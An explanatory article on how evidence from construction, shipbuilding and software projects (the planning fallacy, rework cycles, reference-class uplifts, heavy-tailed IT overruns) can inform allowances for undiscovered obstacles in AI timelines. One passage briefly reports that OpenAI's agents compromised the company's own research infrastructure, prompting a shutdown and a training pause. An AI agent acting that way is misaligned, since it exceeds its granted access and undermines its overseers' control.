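# What large engineering projects teach about estimating undiscovered obstacles on AI roadmaps

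## Known gaps and the obstacles nobody has listed

An undiscovered obstacle is a problem that a project must solve to reach its goal but that nobody has yet put on the plan. Engineers and managers often call these problems unknown unknowns. Builders of tunnels, opera houses and software systems have run into them for decades, and their accounts give some idea of how far estimates tend to fall short. Research on advanced AI has a much shorter record, but companies and forecasters still attach dates to its milestones. The question is whether the older record can help anyone decide how much time to allow for problems that no one can name yet.

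An AI roadmap consists of a goal, the gaps between present systems and that goal, and usually dates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), for example, sets a goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and reports that the company's coding agents, programs that carry out multi-step work on their own, still need a lot of human steering on longer tasks. A timeline forecast has the same parts, but its author may not be the one doing the work. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the group behind the AI 2027 forecast, gives mid-2028 as one author's even-odds date for the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

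Some of the problems on the way to such a goal are already known, and their size can be estimated. OpenAI, for example, can estimate how often its agents finish a research task without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. A planner would still have to extrapolate from those figures to get a date, but can see how much of the gap is left and how fast it has been closing.

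Other problems are on the list, but nobody knows how big they are. OpenAI writes that it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. People are working on that problem, but solving it might take two years or twenty.

OpenAI met something close to an undiscovered obstacle in July 2026, when it found that its agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training, and it paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. People had worried about misbehaving agents for years, so the general problem was already known, but the particular failure and the repair work it required became apparent only when it happened. Whether an obstacle counts as undiscovered therefore depends on how detailed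 the plan is. A heading as broad as "security" or "alignment" covers almost any surprise, so a forecaster who allows generous time for it and then adds more for undiscovered obstacles may be counting the same problems twice.

### The planning fallacy

People who plan a project by imagining its steps tend to underestimate its time and cost, even when they know that similar projects ran over. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) named this tendency the planning fallacy and traced it to the kind of evidence people use. Singular information is about the case at hand, such as the author and plot of a new novel whose sales a publisher wants to predict. Distributional information is about how similar cases turned out, such as the sales of other novels. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely mainly on singular information, even when it is scanty, and give too little weight to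 distributional information.

Their example was a building that opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather is good. Each mishap is unlikely, so a planner who considers them one by one can reasonably set each aside, but the chance that at least one happens can still be high. With twenty independent possible mishaps, each with a 5% chance of happening, it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

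Planners who know this often add some slack. Kahneman and Tversky thought the slack was rarely enough, because people adjust their original figure too little. They recommended that planners ask how long similar projects usually take instead of trying to work out how the plan might fail. Forecasters now call it the inside view when someone predicts from the details of the case, and the outside view when someone predicts from what happened in similar cases.

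In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman gives an example of the difference from his own work. In the 1970s he led a team in Israel writing a high school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, the members each wrote down how much longer they needed, and every estimate was between one and a half and two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. The expert, who had shared the group's optimism a few minutes earlier, recalled that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took another eight years to finish the book.

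Kahneman calls the closeness of that match a fluke, and the figures came from one man's memory. The causes of the delay are more instructive. Kahneman blames the team's failure to allow for unknown unknowns, such as divorces, illnesses and trouble coordinating with bureaucracies. These had little to do with the difficulty of writing a textbook, and a more careful list of the remaining chapters would not have included them.

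*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) provides firmer evidence. The researchers telephoned 37 psychology students in the last semester of an honors thesis course and asked when each would hand in the thesis. The students' best guesses averaged 33.9 days, but they actually took an average of 55.5, and only 29.7% finished by the date they had guessed. They also predicted when they would finish if everything went as poorly as it possibly could, and only 48.7% finished by that date. The averages understate the delay because they leave out four students who had still not finished two semesters later. The guesses were still useful for comparing students, since those who expected to take longer than their classmates generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times.

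Buehler and colleagues had 78 other students say their thoughts aloud while predicting when they would finish a piece of schoolwork. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts concerned plans for the work and 3% concerned possible problems. The students were 83.5% certain of their predictions, but 43.6% of them finished by the date they had predicted.

Remembering past delays did not correct this optimism. In a further experiment by Buehler and colleagues, students had one or two weeks to complete a computer assignment that took about an hour. Those who first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished still predicted 5.3 days on average and took 6.3. Another group also described how the new assignment could plausibly end up finishing at their usual time. They predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0. Their typical error was still about two days, but they now guessed too late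 as often as too early. So an outside view can remove a lean towards optimism without showing which particular project will be late.

Buehler and colleagues speculate that these students came to expect some delay, without knowing what would cause it, and so moved their dates later. An allowance for undiscovered obstacles similarly has to add time for problems nobody has identified.

*Backward planning*, a paper on ways to improve such predictions, recounts that later researchers found the same underestimation in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks. But the planning fallacy covers more than undiscovered obstacles. A thesis is a small job for one person, and many of the delays probably came from other commitments or procrastination, which the students knew about. In public construction, as Buehler and colleagues point out, promoters may also lower their estimates on purpose to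 win approval. A forecaster who uses the record of late projects to correct an estimate is therefore correcting for all of these causes, not just for undiscovered obstacles.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter joked about this difficulty in his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). Under Hofstadter's law, a task "always takes longer than you expect", even when you have allowed for Hofstadter's law. His example came from AI. People used to estimate that a computer would be world chess champion in ten years, and ten years later it still seemed more than ten years away. (The computer Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.) Taken literally, the law makes every allowance too small, so nobody could use it to plan. The student experiments support a milder claim. Half of the thesis writers finished later than even their worst-case predictions, but the students who connected their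 past experience to the current task made predictions that were about right on average.

### Measuring how far an estimate missed

The outside view needs similar cases, and sometimes there are hardly any. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of an effective cure for leukemia as an example of a problem so nearly unique that an expert must work from the case alone. Advanced AI may be another. But *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes a strong tendency among decision makers to treat their own problems as unique. Kahneman and Tversky suggested a partial solution to the lack of similar cases, which was to compare projects by the percentage by which each overshot its estimate. This works even for projects in different technologies that can't be compared in dollars or months.

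The overrun ratio is the actual cost or time divided by the estimate, so 1.0 means on target. In 1957, the planners of the Sydney Opera House expected to finish it early in 1963 for $7 million, according to figures that Buehler and colleagues quote. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 at a cost of $102 million. The overrun ratio was about 14.6 for cost and nearly 3 for time.

How we summarize overruns across several projects matters a good deal. Imagine five projects, each estimated at ten months, that actually took 9, 10, 12, 15 and 54 months. Their overrun ratios, actual time divided by estimated time, are 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 5.4. The median, or middle value, is 1.2. The mean is 2.0, higher than four of the five ratios, because the one disaster pulls it up. The 80th percentile, the value that four in five cases stay at or below, is 1.5, so a planner who wanted a four-in-five chance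 of keeping a promise would turn an estimate of ten months into fifteen.

If the last project had taken 540 months instead of 54, the median would still be 1.2, while the mean would jump to 11.7. A distribution has a heavy tail when extreme values like this are far more common than under a bell curve. The mean of a small sample from such a distribution is not very informative, because it depends so much on whether the sample includes an extreme overrun. The thesis students' results were lopsided in the same way, but less extreme. One cluster finished within five or ten days of their best guess, others finished late by widely varying amounts, some very late, and almost nobody finished well ahead. The average miss was 22.6 days.

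Forecasters can also give a range instead of a single date, but these ranges are often too narrow. When people in experiments named limits that they were 98% sure contained some quantity, Kahneman and Tversky report that the true value typically fell outside those limits more than 25% of the time, instead of the expected 2% or so. One cause they give is that experts tacitly assume normal conditions, leaving out war, depression or sabotage. A range of dates for an AI milestone has the same weakness if its author assumes that the list of gaps is complete. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature did not show this overconfidence, and Kahneman and Tversky credit the steady repetition and feedback in their work. Someone forecasting a milestone that can only happen once gets much less practice.

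### What an allowance has to contain

Forecasters often allow for undiscovered obstacles with a single adjustment, such as adding a year or doubling the estimate. Any such adjustment implies assumptions, even if the forecaster hasn't considered them, about the number of obstacles, the size of each, whether people must clear them in sequence or can work on them in parallel, and how fast people clear them.

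Suppose there are *n* obstacles with sizes *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, measured in months of work at today's pace, and let *r* be the speed of work relative to today. If work on each obstacle can't start until the previous one is solved, the delay is (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ) / *r*. If separate teams can start on all of them at once, with enough people and computing power for each, the delay is only the largest *s* divided by *r*.

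Six obstacles that take 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 9 months to resolve would cause 18 months of delay if tackled in sequence, or 9 if tackled in parallel. If AI tools triple the speed of work, those delays fall to 6 and 3 months. Two forecasters who expect the same obstacles could therefore differ by up to 15 months, depending on their assumptions about parallel work and AI speedup.

The nine-month obstacle also accounts for half of the delay if the obstacles are handled in sequence. If they are handled in parallel, removing it would cut the delay from nine months to three. The median obstacle in the example takes two months, and multiplying that by six gives twelve months, well short of the real total of eighteen. Multiplying the mean of three months by six gives the right total. A forecaster who has a typical obstacle in mind will underestimate the sum whenever a few obstacles are much larger than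 the rest.

Real projects mix the two arrangements. Some obstacles stay hidden behind others, because nobody can find out what is wrong with the second stage of a system until the first stage works, and extra staff cannot do much about that. OpenAI describes AI research as a process in which a failure at any one step can hold up the whole loop. But it also reports that after it placed security restrictions on Astra, its most advanced class of models, in August 2026, researchers shifted to other models. In the following week, the computing power going to Astra in the reinforcement learning work it analyzed fell by 59.2%, and the shift to other models made up for about 85% of the drop. This shows how quickly researchers can redirect computing power, but not whether the other work brought the original goal any closer.

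AI differs from tunnels and opera houses most in speed, because AI agents already do part of the work of AI research, whereas a half-finished tunnel doesn't help anyone dig. The agents are better at some tasks than others. EconoTimes gives OpenAI's estimates of their unaided success as 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. A single value of *r* doesn't capture this spread. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become important bottlenecks. If undiscovered obstacles fall mostly among those tasks, people may clear them at close to today's pace even while work on all the listed obstacles speeds up.

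## How unplanned work builds up inside a project

Projects overrun partly because planners leave out tasks and partly because people have to redo work they thought they had finished. Both kinds of extra work can stay hidden for months. Until people discover it, the project looks closer to completion than it is, and a finish date estimated from its reported progress will be too early.

The standard model of this process came out of a legal dispute. In the 1970s Ingalls Shipbuilding, part of Litton Industries, ran over cost and schedule on two multibillion-dollar shipbuilding programs and brought a $500 million claim against the US Navy. The consultant Kenneth Cooper's *Naval Ship Production* (1980) describes the computer simulation Ingalls used to estimate the cost of the disruption the Navy had caused. It was an early use of system dynamics, a method of simulating how quantities build up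 and drain away over time. According to the System Dynamics Society's *Litton Wins $500M Settlement in Shipbuilding Project Dispute*, modelers have since applied the same core structure, now called the rework cycle, hundreds of times. Ingalls had a financial interest in the result, which is a reason for caution about its figures, but the basic accounting is simple enough to check by hand.

### The rework cycle

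*The rework cycle* (Cooper, 1993) describes a project in which every task starts in a pool of work to do. How fast people work through the pool depends on how many people there are and how productive they are. They do some fraction of the tasks correctly, which Cooper calls "quality". The rest become undiscovered rework, tasks that the project reports as done because nobody has noticed their errors or omissions. Months or even years later, a test or another piece of work exposes the fault, and the task becomes known rework. People then redo it and may get it wrong again, so some tasks go around the cycle several times.

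Suppose a project has 1,000 tasks and people get 80% of them right on each pass. The first pass leaves 200 faulty tasks, redoing those 200 leaves 40, and redoing those 40 leaves 8. The total effort is 1,000 + 200 + 40 + 8 + …, which comes to 1,000 / 0.8, or the effort of doing 1,250 tasks once. In general, if people get a fraction *q* of tasks right on each pass, *N* tasks take the effort of *N* / *q*. If nobody has found a fault by the end of the first pass, the team reports that the project is 100% complete. The true figure is 80%, whether we count correct tasks (800 of 1,000) or effort (1,000 of 1,250).

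The delay before a team discovers its faults determines when it learns about the extra work. Suppose the team can do 100 tasks a month and plans to finish in ten months. In one version of the project, it discovers faults one month after making them, and in the other, five months after.

| End of month | Reported done, one-month delay | Correct, one-month delay | Reported done, five-month delay | Correct, five-month delay |
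|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 420 | 400 | 500 | 400 |
| 10 | 820 | 800 | 900 | 800 |
| 12 | 980 | 960 | 980 | 896 |
| 14 | 996 | 992 | 980 | 928 |
| 16 | 999 | 998 | 980 | 960 |

The team makes errors at the same rate in both versions. With the one-month delay, its manager can see by month 5 that the project is behind, and still has half the schedule left to respond. With the five-month delay, the project looks exactly on time at month 5. Reported completion then stays at 98% from month 11 to month 16, as the team discovers old errors about as fast as it fixes them. Extra staff would not help much then, because the team knows of only 20 tasks a month that need work. The team has 99% of its tasks right by month 14 with the one-month delay and by month 22 with the five-month delay.

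The delay in discovering faults often shrinks as a project nears its end, because people assemble and test the whole system. A student exercise in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Product Development Recitation* (2013) assumes that the average delay stays at about four months until the work is half complete, then falls to a tenth of that by the end. Faults from many earlier months are then discovered close together.

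The simple formula also leaves out the damage that a hidden fault does to later work. Lyneis (2012), in *Project Dynamics*, simulates a project of 1,000 tasks with a normal quality of 85%. The formula gives 1,176 person-months, and the planners have budgeted 1,200, including 200 for rework, but the simulated project takes 1,570. In the model, undiscovered errors lower the quality of the work built on them, so even a plan with a sensible allowance for rework can fall well short.

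Managers can make this worse. Ford, Lyneis and Taylor, in *Project Controls to Minimize Cost and Schedule Overruns*, summarize a 2007 review by Lyneis and Ford of decades of such models. When a project falls behind, managers usually hire more people or press staff to work faster or longer. Hurried and tired people make more mistakes, and newcomers take up experienced workers' time. The extra mistakes put the project further behind, so managers apply more pressure.

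### How much rework projects contain

Engineers can estimate quality by counting revisions. If 350 of 500 revised drawings need revising again, the quality of that round was 1 − 350/500, or 30%. A companion article, *The Rework Cycle* (Cooper, 1993), reports values from dozens of development projects, ranging from 90% to below 10%. Commercial software did best, needing from a little rework to one and a half extra rounds of work. The design of large construction projects took about half a round to two and a half rounds extra. Advanced military aerospace projects, which usually included a lot of research, typically took at least four extra rounds, so people did the equivalent of the original design work at least five times. Cooper concludes that quality falls as the technological leap gets larger.

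These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary projects because, as Cooper acknowledges, managers rarely call in consultants when a project is going smoothly. Forecasters also can't use the figures directly as overrun ratios, since a good plan already includes some rework, and a project that budgets for two rounds of work and needs two has not overrun.

Cooper also found that design faults typically went unnoticed for between a quarter and three quarters of the planned design period. One client, with a thousand people on a project, thought it was about two thirds to three quarters complete. After another year of work, it seemed no further along. Cooper estimated that the project had gone from about 30% complete to about 60%, but the progress didn't show because people had spent the year finding and fixing faults in work they had already counted as complete.

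*Overcoming the 90% Syndrome* (Ford and Sterman, 2003) describes two computer chip projects, one planned for 34 weeks that took 81 and another planned for 39 that took 69. At their original deadlines, they appeared to be 79% and 73% complete. Managers had scheduled the first project as a single pass from design to production, but tests of its first prototype exposed major problems, and tests of its second exposed more. The term "90% syndrome" refers to projects that get most of the way on time and then stall. *Understanding the "90% Syndrome" in Software Project Management* (Abdel-Hamid, 1988) attributes it to a low initial estimate combined with poor measurement of progress.

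People also hide some of this work on purpose. At one large defense contractor, the weekly meeting of team leaders was called the liars' club because everyone kept quiet about being late and hoped someone else would have to confess first. *The Liar's Club* (Ford and Sterman, 2003) simulates the 39-week chip project with and without this behavior. When the teams before the final test stage concealed every fault they found, the project finished 15 weeks later than when they concealed none, and total effort rose from 134% to 200% of the original scope. The exact numbers depend on a model fitted to a single project. An outsider reading a company's roadmap can't distinguish a problem the company has kept quiet about from one it hasn't found.

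### Tasks missing from the plan

Unlike rework, which starts from a planned task, some work is missing from the plan entirely. *On the Utility of Historical Project Statistics for Cost and Schedule Estimation* (Abdel-Hamid, 1990) gives the example of NASA's software for controlling the DE-A satellite. NASA expected the program to have 16,000 instructions, but it ended up with 24,400. The effort doubled from an estimated 1,100 person-days to 2,200. If effort had risen only in proportion to the number of instructions, it would have reached about 1,680 person-days, so the larger program explains roughly half of the increase.

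Software planners tend to think of a program's main functions and forget the less visible parts, such as handling errors, displaying help messages and moving data around. The management researchers Ranga Ramasesh and Tyson Browning distinguish problems like these, which a team could have found by looking, from those nobody could have foreseen. An experienced programmer knows, for example, that software has to handle errors. Requirements can also grow because a customer asks for something new, which a more careful initial list might still have missed.

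NASA's team discovered the missing tasks gradually, but its managers kept to the original schedule through most of design and coding. Abdel-Hamid explains that people seldom bother to revise a whole estimate for one small task. Ten extra days matter much less when 2,000 remain than when 20 do. Early in a software project, people also tend to measure progress as the share of budgeted time they have spent, so progress always appears to match the plan until the budget has nearly run out.

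DE-A exceeded its effort estimate by much more than its schedule. The project took 380 working days instead of 320, or 1.19 times the estimate, while effort was 2.0 times the estimate. The satellite's launch depended on the software, so managers hired heavily near the end to protect the date. A forecaster who looked only at the delay would have missed most of the unplanned work. An AI company with plenty of money and computing power might similarly absorb some obstacles without much delay, if extra resources can solve them.

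Abdel-Hamid also reran DE-A in a simulation he had developed with Stuart Madnick from a field study of managers at five organizations. With a starting estimate of 3,500 person-days, the simulated project used 3,516 and took 243 days. With an estimate of 1,305, it used 2,588 and took 316 days. The project finished sooner with the larger estimate, but it used the whole allowance. Past outcomes therefore depend partly on what the planners predicted, which makes it harder to treat them as a neutral record of how much work a project needed.

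It is hard to establish how much delay comes from forgotten tasks across the software industry. Van Genuchten (1991), in *Why is software late?*, classified the reasons for differences between plan and reality in 160 software development activities that took more than 15,000 hours. Classifying each activity separately is more precise than asking a manager why a project was late, but the reasons researchers find still depend a good deal on their methods. Jørgensen and Moløkken, in *Understanding Reasons for Errors in Software Effort Estimates*, compared interviews at one software company with written reports on 68 completed projects and a statistical analysis of the same projects. The apparent reasons for estimation errors varied with the employee's role and with how the data were collected and analyzed. Any estimate of the share of delay due to unplanned tasks would depend on the same factors.

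Forecasters may be able to predict delays without sorting out the causes. *Factors Affecting On-Time Delivery in Large-Scale Agile Software Development* (Kula, Greuter and colleagues, 2021) reports that project size, the number of dependencies, past delivery performance and how well team members knew each other helped explain a large part of the deviation from schedule. A planner can know most of these at the start, before anyone has discovered a missing task.

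### Breaking a task into parts

An obvious way to find missing tasks is to break a job into steps before estimating it, which psychologists call unpacking. In *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*, Moher recounts a 2004 study by Kruger and Evans in which people who unpacked a task gave longer estimates and underestimated less. Forsyth and Burt found a similar benefit in 2008 from estimating each part separately and adding up the times, according to a Colby College summary.

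The effect is not reliable, however. Huang (2021) randomly assigned online workers to one of two surveys and did not find that unpacking a to-do list reduced the planning fallacy. Carney (2023) found that unpacking lengthened estimates only under aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance rather than a lack of knowledge. If that result holds up, unpacking may do little to lengthen estimates for a research plan, where the main uncertainty is often about what will work.

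Even when unpacking succeeds, it can only add steps that someone can name. A team planning satellite software might remember the error messages, but it could not list the repair of a design flaw it has yet to make. A forecaster who has unpacked a roadmap carefully still needs an allowance for what is missing, though probably a smaller one than for a rough plan. Adding the full overrun from past projects with rough plans would double-count the tasks that unpacking had already added.

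### Late tests and quiet periods

One of Cooper's clients kept missing the release dates it announced for new products. Its engineers tested a prototype of the whole system only when each product was nearly finished. On Cooper's advice, the company began testing much earlier. Its managers found it a bit alarming to discover problems so early, and testing cost more, but total time and cost fell significantly. Cooper adds that earlier testing helps less when quality is very low, because people then get most of the repairs wrong too.

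AI roadmaps can have the same weakness if the tests are much easier or shorter than the goal. Suppose a company wants an AI system that can run a research project for three months, but tests it only on tasks that last a day. Small errors that build up over weeks would not show in those tests, however quickly the scores rose. The company would find the problem only when it tried a longer project, perhaps shortly before its target date.

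Working on many things at once also affects how soon people find problems. In Ford and Sterman's simulation of the 39-week chip project, overlapping the stages 50% more cut the project's length by 22% but raised the errors left in the finished product from 5% to 6.7% of the project's scope, because people built on faulty work before anyone had checked it. AI agents that let a company pursue more lines of research in parallel could have the same effect. But they could also run more tests and find faults sooner, so the net result depends on whether checking speeds up as much as building does.

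A period without surprises is reassuring only if the remaining problems would probably have surfaced by then. Suppose a forecaster thinks a roadmap has a 50% chance of having a serious hidden flaw, and that such a flaw would take twelve months to surface on average, with the same chance of surfacing at any moment. The flaw would have a 78% chance of staying hidden for three months (*e*^(−3/12)), so three months without surprises would lower the probability that it exists only from 50% to 44%. If such flaws took one month to surface on average, the same three months would lower it to about 5%.

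## Reference-class forecasting and the size of overruns

Reference-class forecasting uses records of how far similar projects overran to work out how much to add to a new estimate. The addition allows for hidden faults that nobody can count before the project starts. The method is a practical version of Kahneman and Tversky's outside view, and governments adopted it largely through the work of the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes its first use in practice, on the cost of large transport projects.

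Reference-class forecasting adds money or time to an estimate without identifying what will go wrong, so its allowance covers every cause of past overruns, not just undiscovered obstacles.

### Working out an uplift

*Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004) set out the procedure for the UK Department for Transport. The planner chooses a class of finished projects that is large enough for statistics but similar enough to the new project, then calculates each one's percentage overrun and sorts the results from smallest to largest. Whoever is paying decides how much risk of an overrun to accept. If they accept a 20% risk, the planner finds the overrun that 80% of past projects stayed within and adds that percentage, called the uplift, to the estimate.

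*Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) explains that the method moves the planner's best guess towards the average of the class. It also replaces the planner's range of likely outcomes with the range seen in past projects, which is usually wider.

Flyvbjerg's 2004 figures came from 252 projects in Europe and North America, of which 172 were roads. Half of the roads overran by no more than 15%, 80% by no more than 32%, and 90% by no more than 45%. A motorway estimated at £100 million would therefore need a budget of £115 million for an even chance of staying within it, £132 million for a four-in-five chance and £145 million for a nine-in-ten chance. Railways needed more. A metro line estimated at £300 million would need an uplift of 57%, or £471 million in total, for a four-in-five chance. (The guidance prints £504 million, which matches its uplift for a nine-in-ten chance.)

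The consultancy Oxford Global Projects revised these figures in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020). With 977 roads in the class, the same motorway would need £116 million for an even chance, almost the same as before, but £147 million for a four-in-five chance. Overruns varied less among the 202 British roads, and using those roads alone gives £118 million and £137 million. The consultancy recommends the British figures for British roads because most of its statistical tests showed a real difference between the two groups.

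The 2004 and 2020 uplifts also apply to different estimates. Planners were supposed to add the 2004 uplifts to a budget that already included a normal contingency, whereas the 2020 uplifts apply to the base cost without contingency. Adding a 2020 uplift to a budget with a 10% contingency would count some of the risk twice.

Delays matter more than costs for most questions about AI timelines, and the update covers both. The figures below measure overruns against the plan that sponsors finally approved.

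| Project type | Cost overrun, median | Cost overrun, 80th percentile | Delay, median | Delay, 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 16% | 47% | 11% | 57% |
| Rail | 19% | 60% | 20% | 61% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 20% | 62% | 4% | 40% |
| Buildings | 13% | 84% | 5% | 68% |
| IT | 0% | 50% | 0% | 58% |

Suppose an AI company plans to reach some goal in 24 months. Depending on which of these five classes we use, it has an even chance of getting there within 24 to 29 months, and a four-in-five chance within 34 to 40 months. The classes agree fairly well, even though they include projects as different as bridges and payroll systems. But in all five, people mostly knew how to build these things before they started, which may not be true of advanced AI.

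A roadmap is usually vaguer than a plan ready for final approval, and vaguer plans need larger uplifts. For roads, the update gives an 80th percentile cost overrun of 47% from final approval, 64% from the outline stage before it and 108% from the earliest strategic outline. The median is 16% at all three stages. According to the update, this is because planners stick close to their early figures and most projects never change much, while a minority change a great deal. However, the 80th percentile rises by exactly 17 and then 44 percentage points for roads, rail, bridges and tunnels, and buildings alike, which suggests that the consultants applied one adjustment to every type instead of measuring each separately. It is plausible that early plans mainly carry a greater risk of extreme overruns, but the exact figures for the two earlier stages deserve less trust than those for final approval.

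### The choice of baseline

Average cost overruns differ a lot between types of project. An early study by Flyvbjerg and two colleagues found averages of 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels and 20% for roads, according to *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016*. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 papers on the method, lists later averages of 96% for dams and 157% for Olympic Games. Other researchers have found much smaller overruns. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2013) cites one study with an average of 7.9% and a Dutch study in which costs rose by 0 to 20%.

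Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of baseline, the estimate against which researchers measure the final cost. In *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013), estimates rose by an average of 19.7% between the formal decision to build and the start of construction. During construction, costs came in 4.5% below the revised estimate. A researcher who used the estimate at the start of construction as the baseline would therefore conclude that these projects were slightly under budget.

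The construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui objected in 2018 that measuring overruns from the decision to build can inflate them, and recommended measuring from the budget in the construction contract instead. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* that the right baseline depends on the question. The contract price is a fair baseline for judging a builder, but checking whether officials had a realistic figure when they approved a project requires the figure they had at the time.

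The earlier baseline seems better for estimating undiscovered obstacles, because problems found between approval and contract were still undiscovered when someone approved the plan. A forecaster who revises an AI date every few months must also choose which forecast to measure error from. The last revision before a milestone will probably be close to the truth, but its small error is little help in deciding how much to add to a date several years away.

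Love and Flyvbjerg also disagree about what causes overruns. Flyvbjerg and his coauthors think the root cause is human bias, either honest optimism or deliberate underestimation. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) describes Love as more cautious about blaming people's behavior and more interested in the project's scope and content, including its dormant problems. Cantarelli and colleagues consider the matter unsettled. Some studies have found estimators too pessimistic, and the original experiments on optimism tested individuals, whereas teams produce the estimates for large projects.

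Reference-class forecasting can work without settling why past projects overran, as long as the same causes affect the new project. It is less clear that they affect AI forecasts. If railways overran mainly because promoters lowered their estimates to win public money, their record is of little use for judging an independent forecaster who gains nothing from an early date. It is more useful if the overruns came mainly from dormant problems. A company announcing its own roadmap to investors is probably more like the railway promoters than an independent forecaster is.

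### Whether the method improves forecasts

Britain made reference-class forecasting compulsory for major public projects in 2003. In the Department for Transport's appraisal guidance, *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* requires this kind of outside view. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, tested whether the 2003 change had worked and found an average overrun of 5% among 39 British transport projects approved after it, compared with 38% in an earlier review of 50 large public projects.

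Much of that improvement may come from the comparison itself. The earlier review, by the consultancy Mott MacDonald, measured many projects from an earlier stage of planning, when more of the cost increase was still to come. Park started counting only after the design was finished. The uplifts also raised budgets, which reduces overruns even if nobody gets better at predicting which projects will be expensive.

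Park's second comparison avoids the first of these problems. It uses 68 American transport projects from the same years, whose planners relied on Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer generates thousands of possible totals by sampling each cost from an assumed range. British planners aimed for budgets with a 50% chance of being enough, and 62% of the 39 British projects stayed within them. A result at least that good would occur by luck about one time in ten if the true chance were 50%, so the British budgets were about right or slightly generous. American planners aimed for a 70% chance, but only 53% of their projects stayed within budget, a shortfall too large to attribute to luck.

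Even with the uplifts, one British project overran by 176%. The median project finished about 5% under budget, so the worst cases account for the average overrun. The British government's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* reports that rail estimates, including uplifts and contingencies, rose by an average of only 7% as projects moved through their stages.

The other tests in Cantarelli and colleagues' review are mixed:

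- For 420 public buildings in Turkey, the method gave the best forecasts before the design was ready, but simple regression did better afterwards.
- A study of 110 transport projects in Iceland saw no urgent need for it, since the existing forecasts were already good.
- A researcher who followed a multibillion-kroner Danish project for years found no improvement, and blamed the politics of the estimating process.
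- For 57 hydropower projects, using the method would have stopped some bad dams but also some good ones, with no overall economic gain.

Some critics also expect sponsors to submit lower estimates once they know someone will add an uplift. Reference-class forecasting seems most useful early on, when there is little detail to work from. That is encouraging for AI roadmaps, although almost all tests of it concern construction.

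### Half of IT projects stay on budget

Software is closer to AI than roads are, and its cost overruns have an unusual distribution. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) uses data on 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014, about half from US government records and the rest from companies. Of these, 4,677 had enough data to calculate a cost overrun ratio.

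The median ratio was 1.0, so the typical project cost what its planners expected. The mean was 1.8 because a small number of projects had extreme overruns. The largest in relative terms was a minor customization job that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

To describe these extreme cases, Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted a power law to the ratios above 2. In a power law, each doubling of the ratio cuts the number of projects beyond it by the same factor. They estimated the exponent, which sets how quickly the tail thins out, at 2.3. If a project's ratio is already above 2, the chance that it exceeds some larger value *x* is then (*x*/2)^(−1.3). So a project that has already cost twice its budget has about a 41% chance of costing more than four times its budget, and about a 12% chance of costing more than ten times. Under a bell curve, such a project would more likely be near its final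 cost.

The paper originally said that 26.5% of projects were in this tail without explaining what the percentage was based on. *Author's clarification* (2023) explains that 495 projects had ratios above 2, which is 26.5% of the 1,870 projects that went over budget and 10.6% of all 4,677. Multiplying 10.6% by the fitted curve's chances above gives about 4.3% of all projects over four times their budget and 1.3% over ten times. The actual share over ten times is a bit higher than the curve predicts.

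### Why a typical margin misses the average

With an exponent of 2.3, the formula gives projects above a ratio of 2 an average ratio of 2 × 1.3/0.3, or about 8.7. These projects are only a tenth of the total, but they contribute about half of the overall mean of 1.8.

This makes the mean very sensitive to details of the tail that are hard to measure. When Flyvbjerg and colleagues repeatedly resampled their data, their estimates of the exponent typically varied by about 0.2. If we keep the other nine tenths of projects as they are, raising the exponent to 2.5 lowers the overall mean to about 1.5, and lowering it to 2.1 raises the mean to about 3.2. The median stays at 1.0 throughout.

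A manager who based a safety margin on the median IT project would add nothing. The 2020 update gives a 50% uplift for a four-in-five chance of staying within budget, but even that leaves a budget of 1.5 times the estimate, which is below the average cost in the 2022 study. Flyvbjerg's 2004 guidance suggested the median uplift for organizations that fund many projects, since savings on some would pay for overruns on others. This works when the median and the mean are close. An organization that followed this rule for many IT projects of equal size would set aside nothing extra and spend 80% more than it planned, if its projects resembled those in the 2022 study. The 2020 update recommends a mean for economic appraisals, but leaves out the top and bottom 5% of projects to keep it stable, which lowers the average IT overrun to 42%.

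Similarly, a forecaster of AI progress could be fairly confident about the median delay but have very little idea of the mean. The median and the chance of a very long delay would be more informative than a single expected date.

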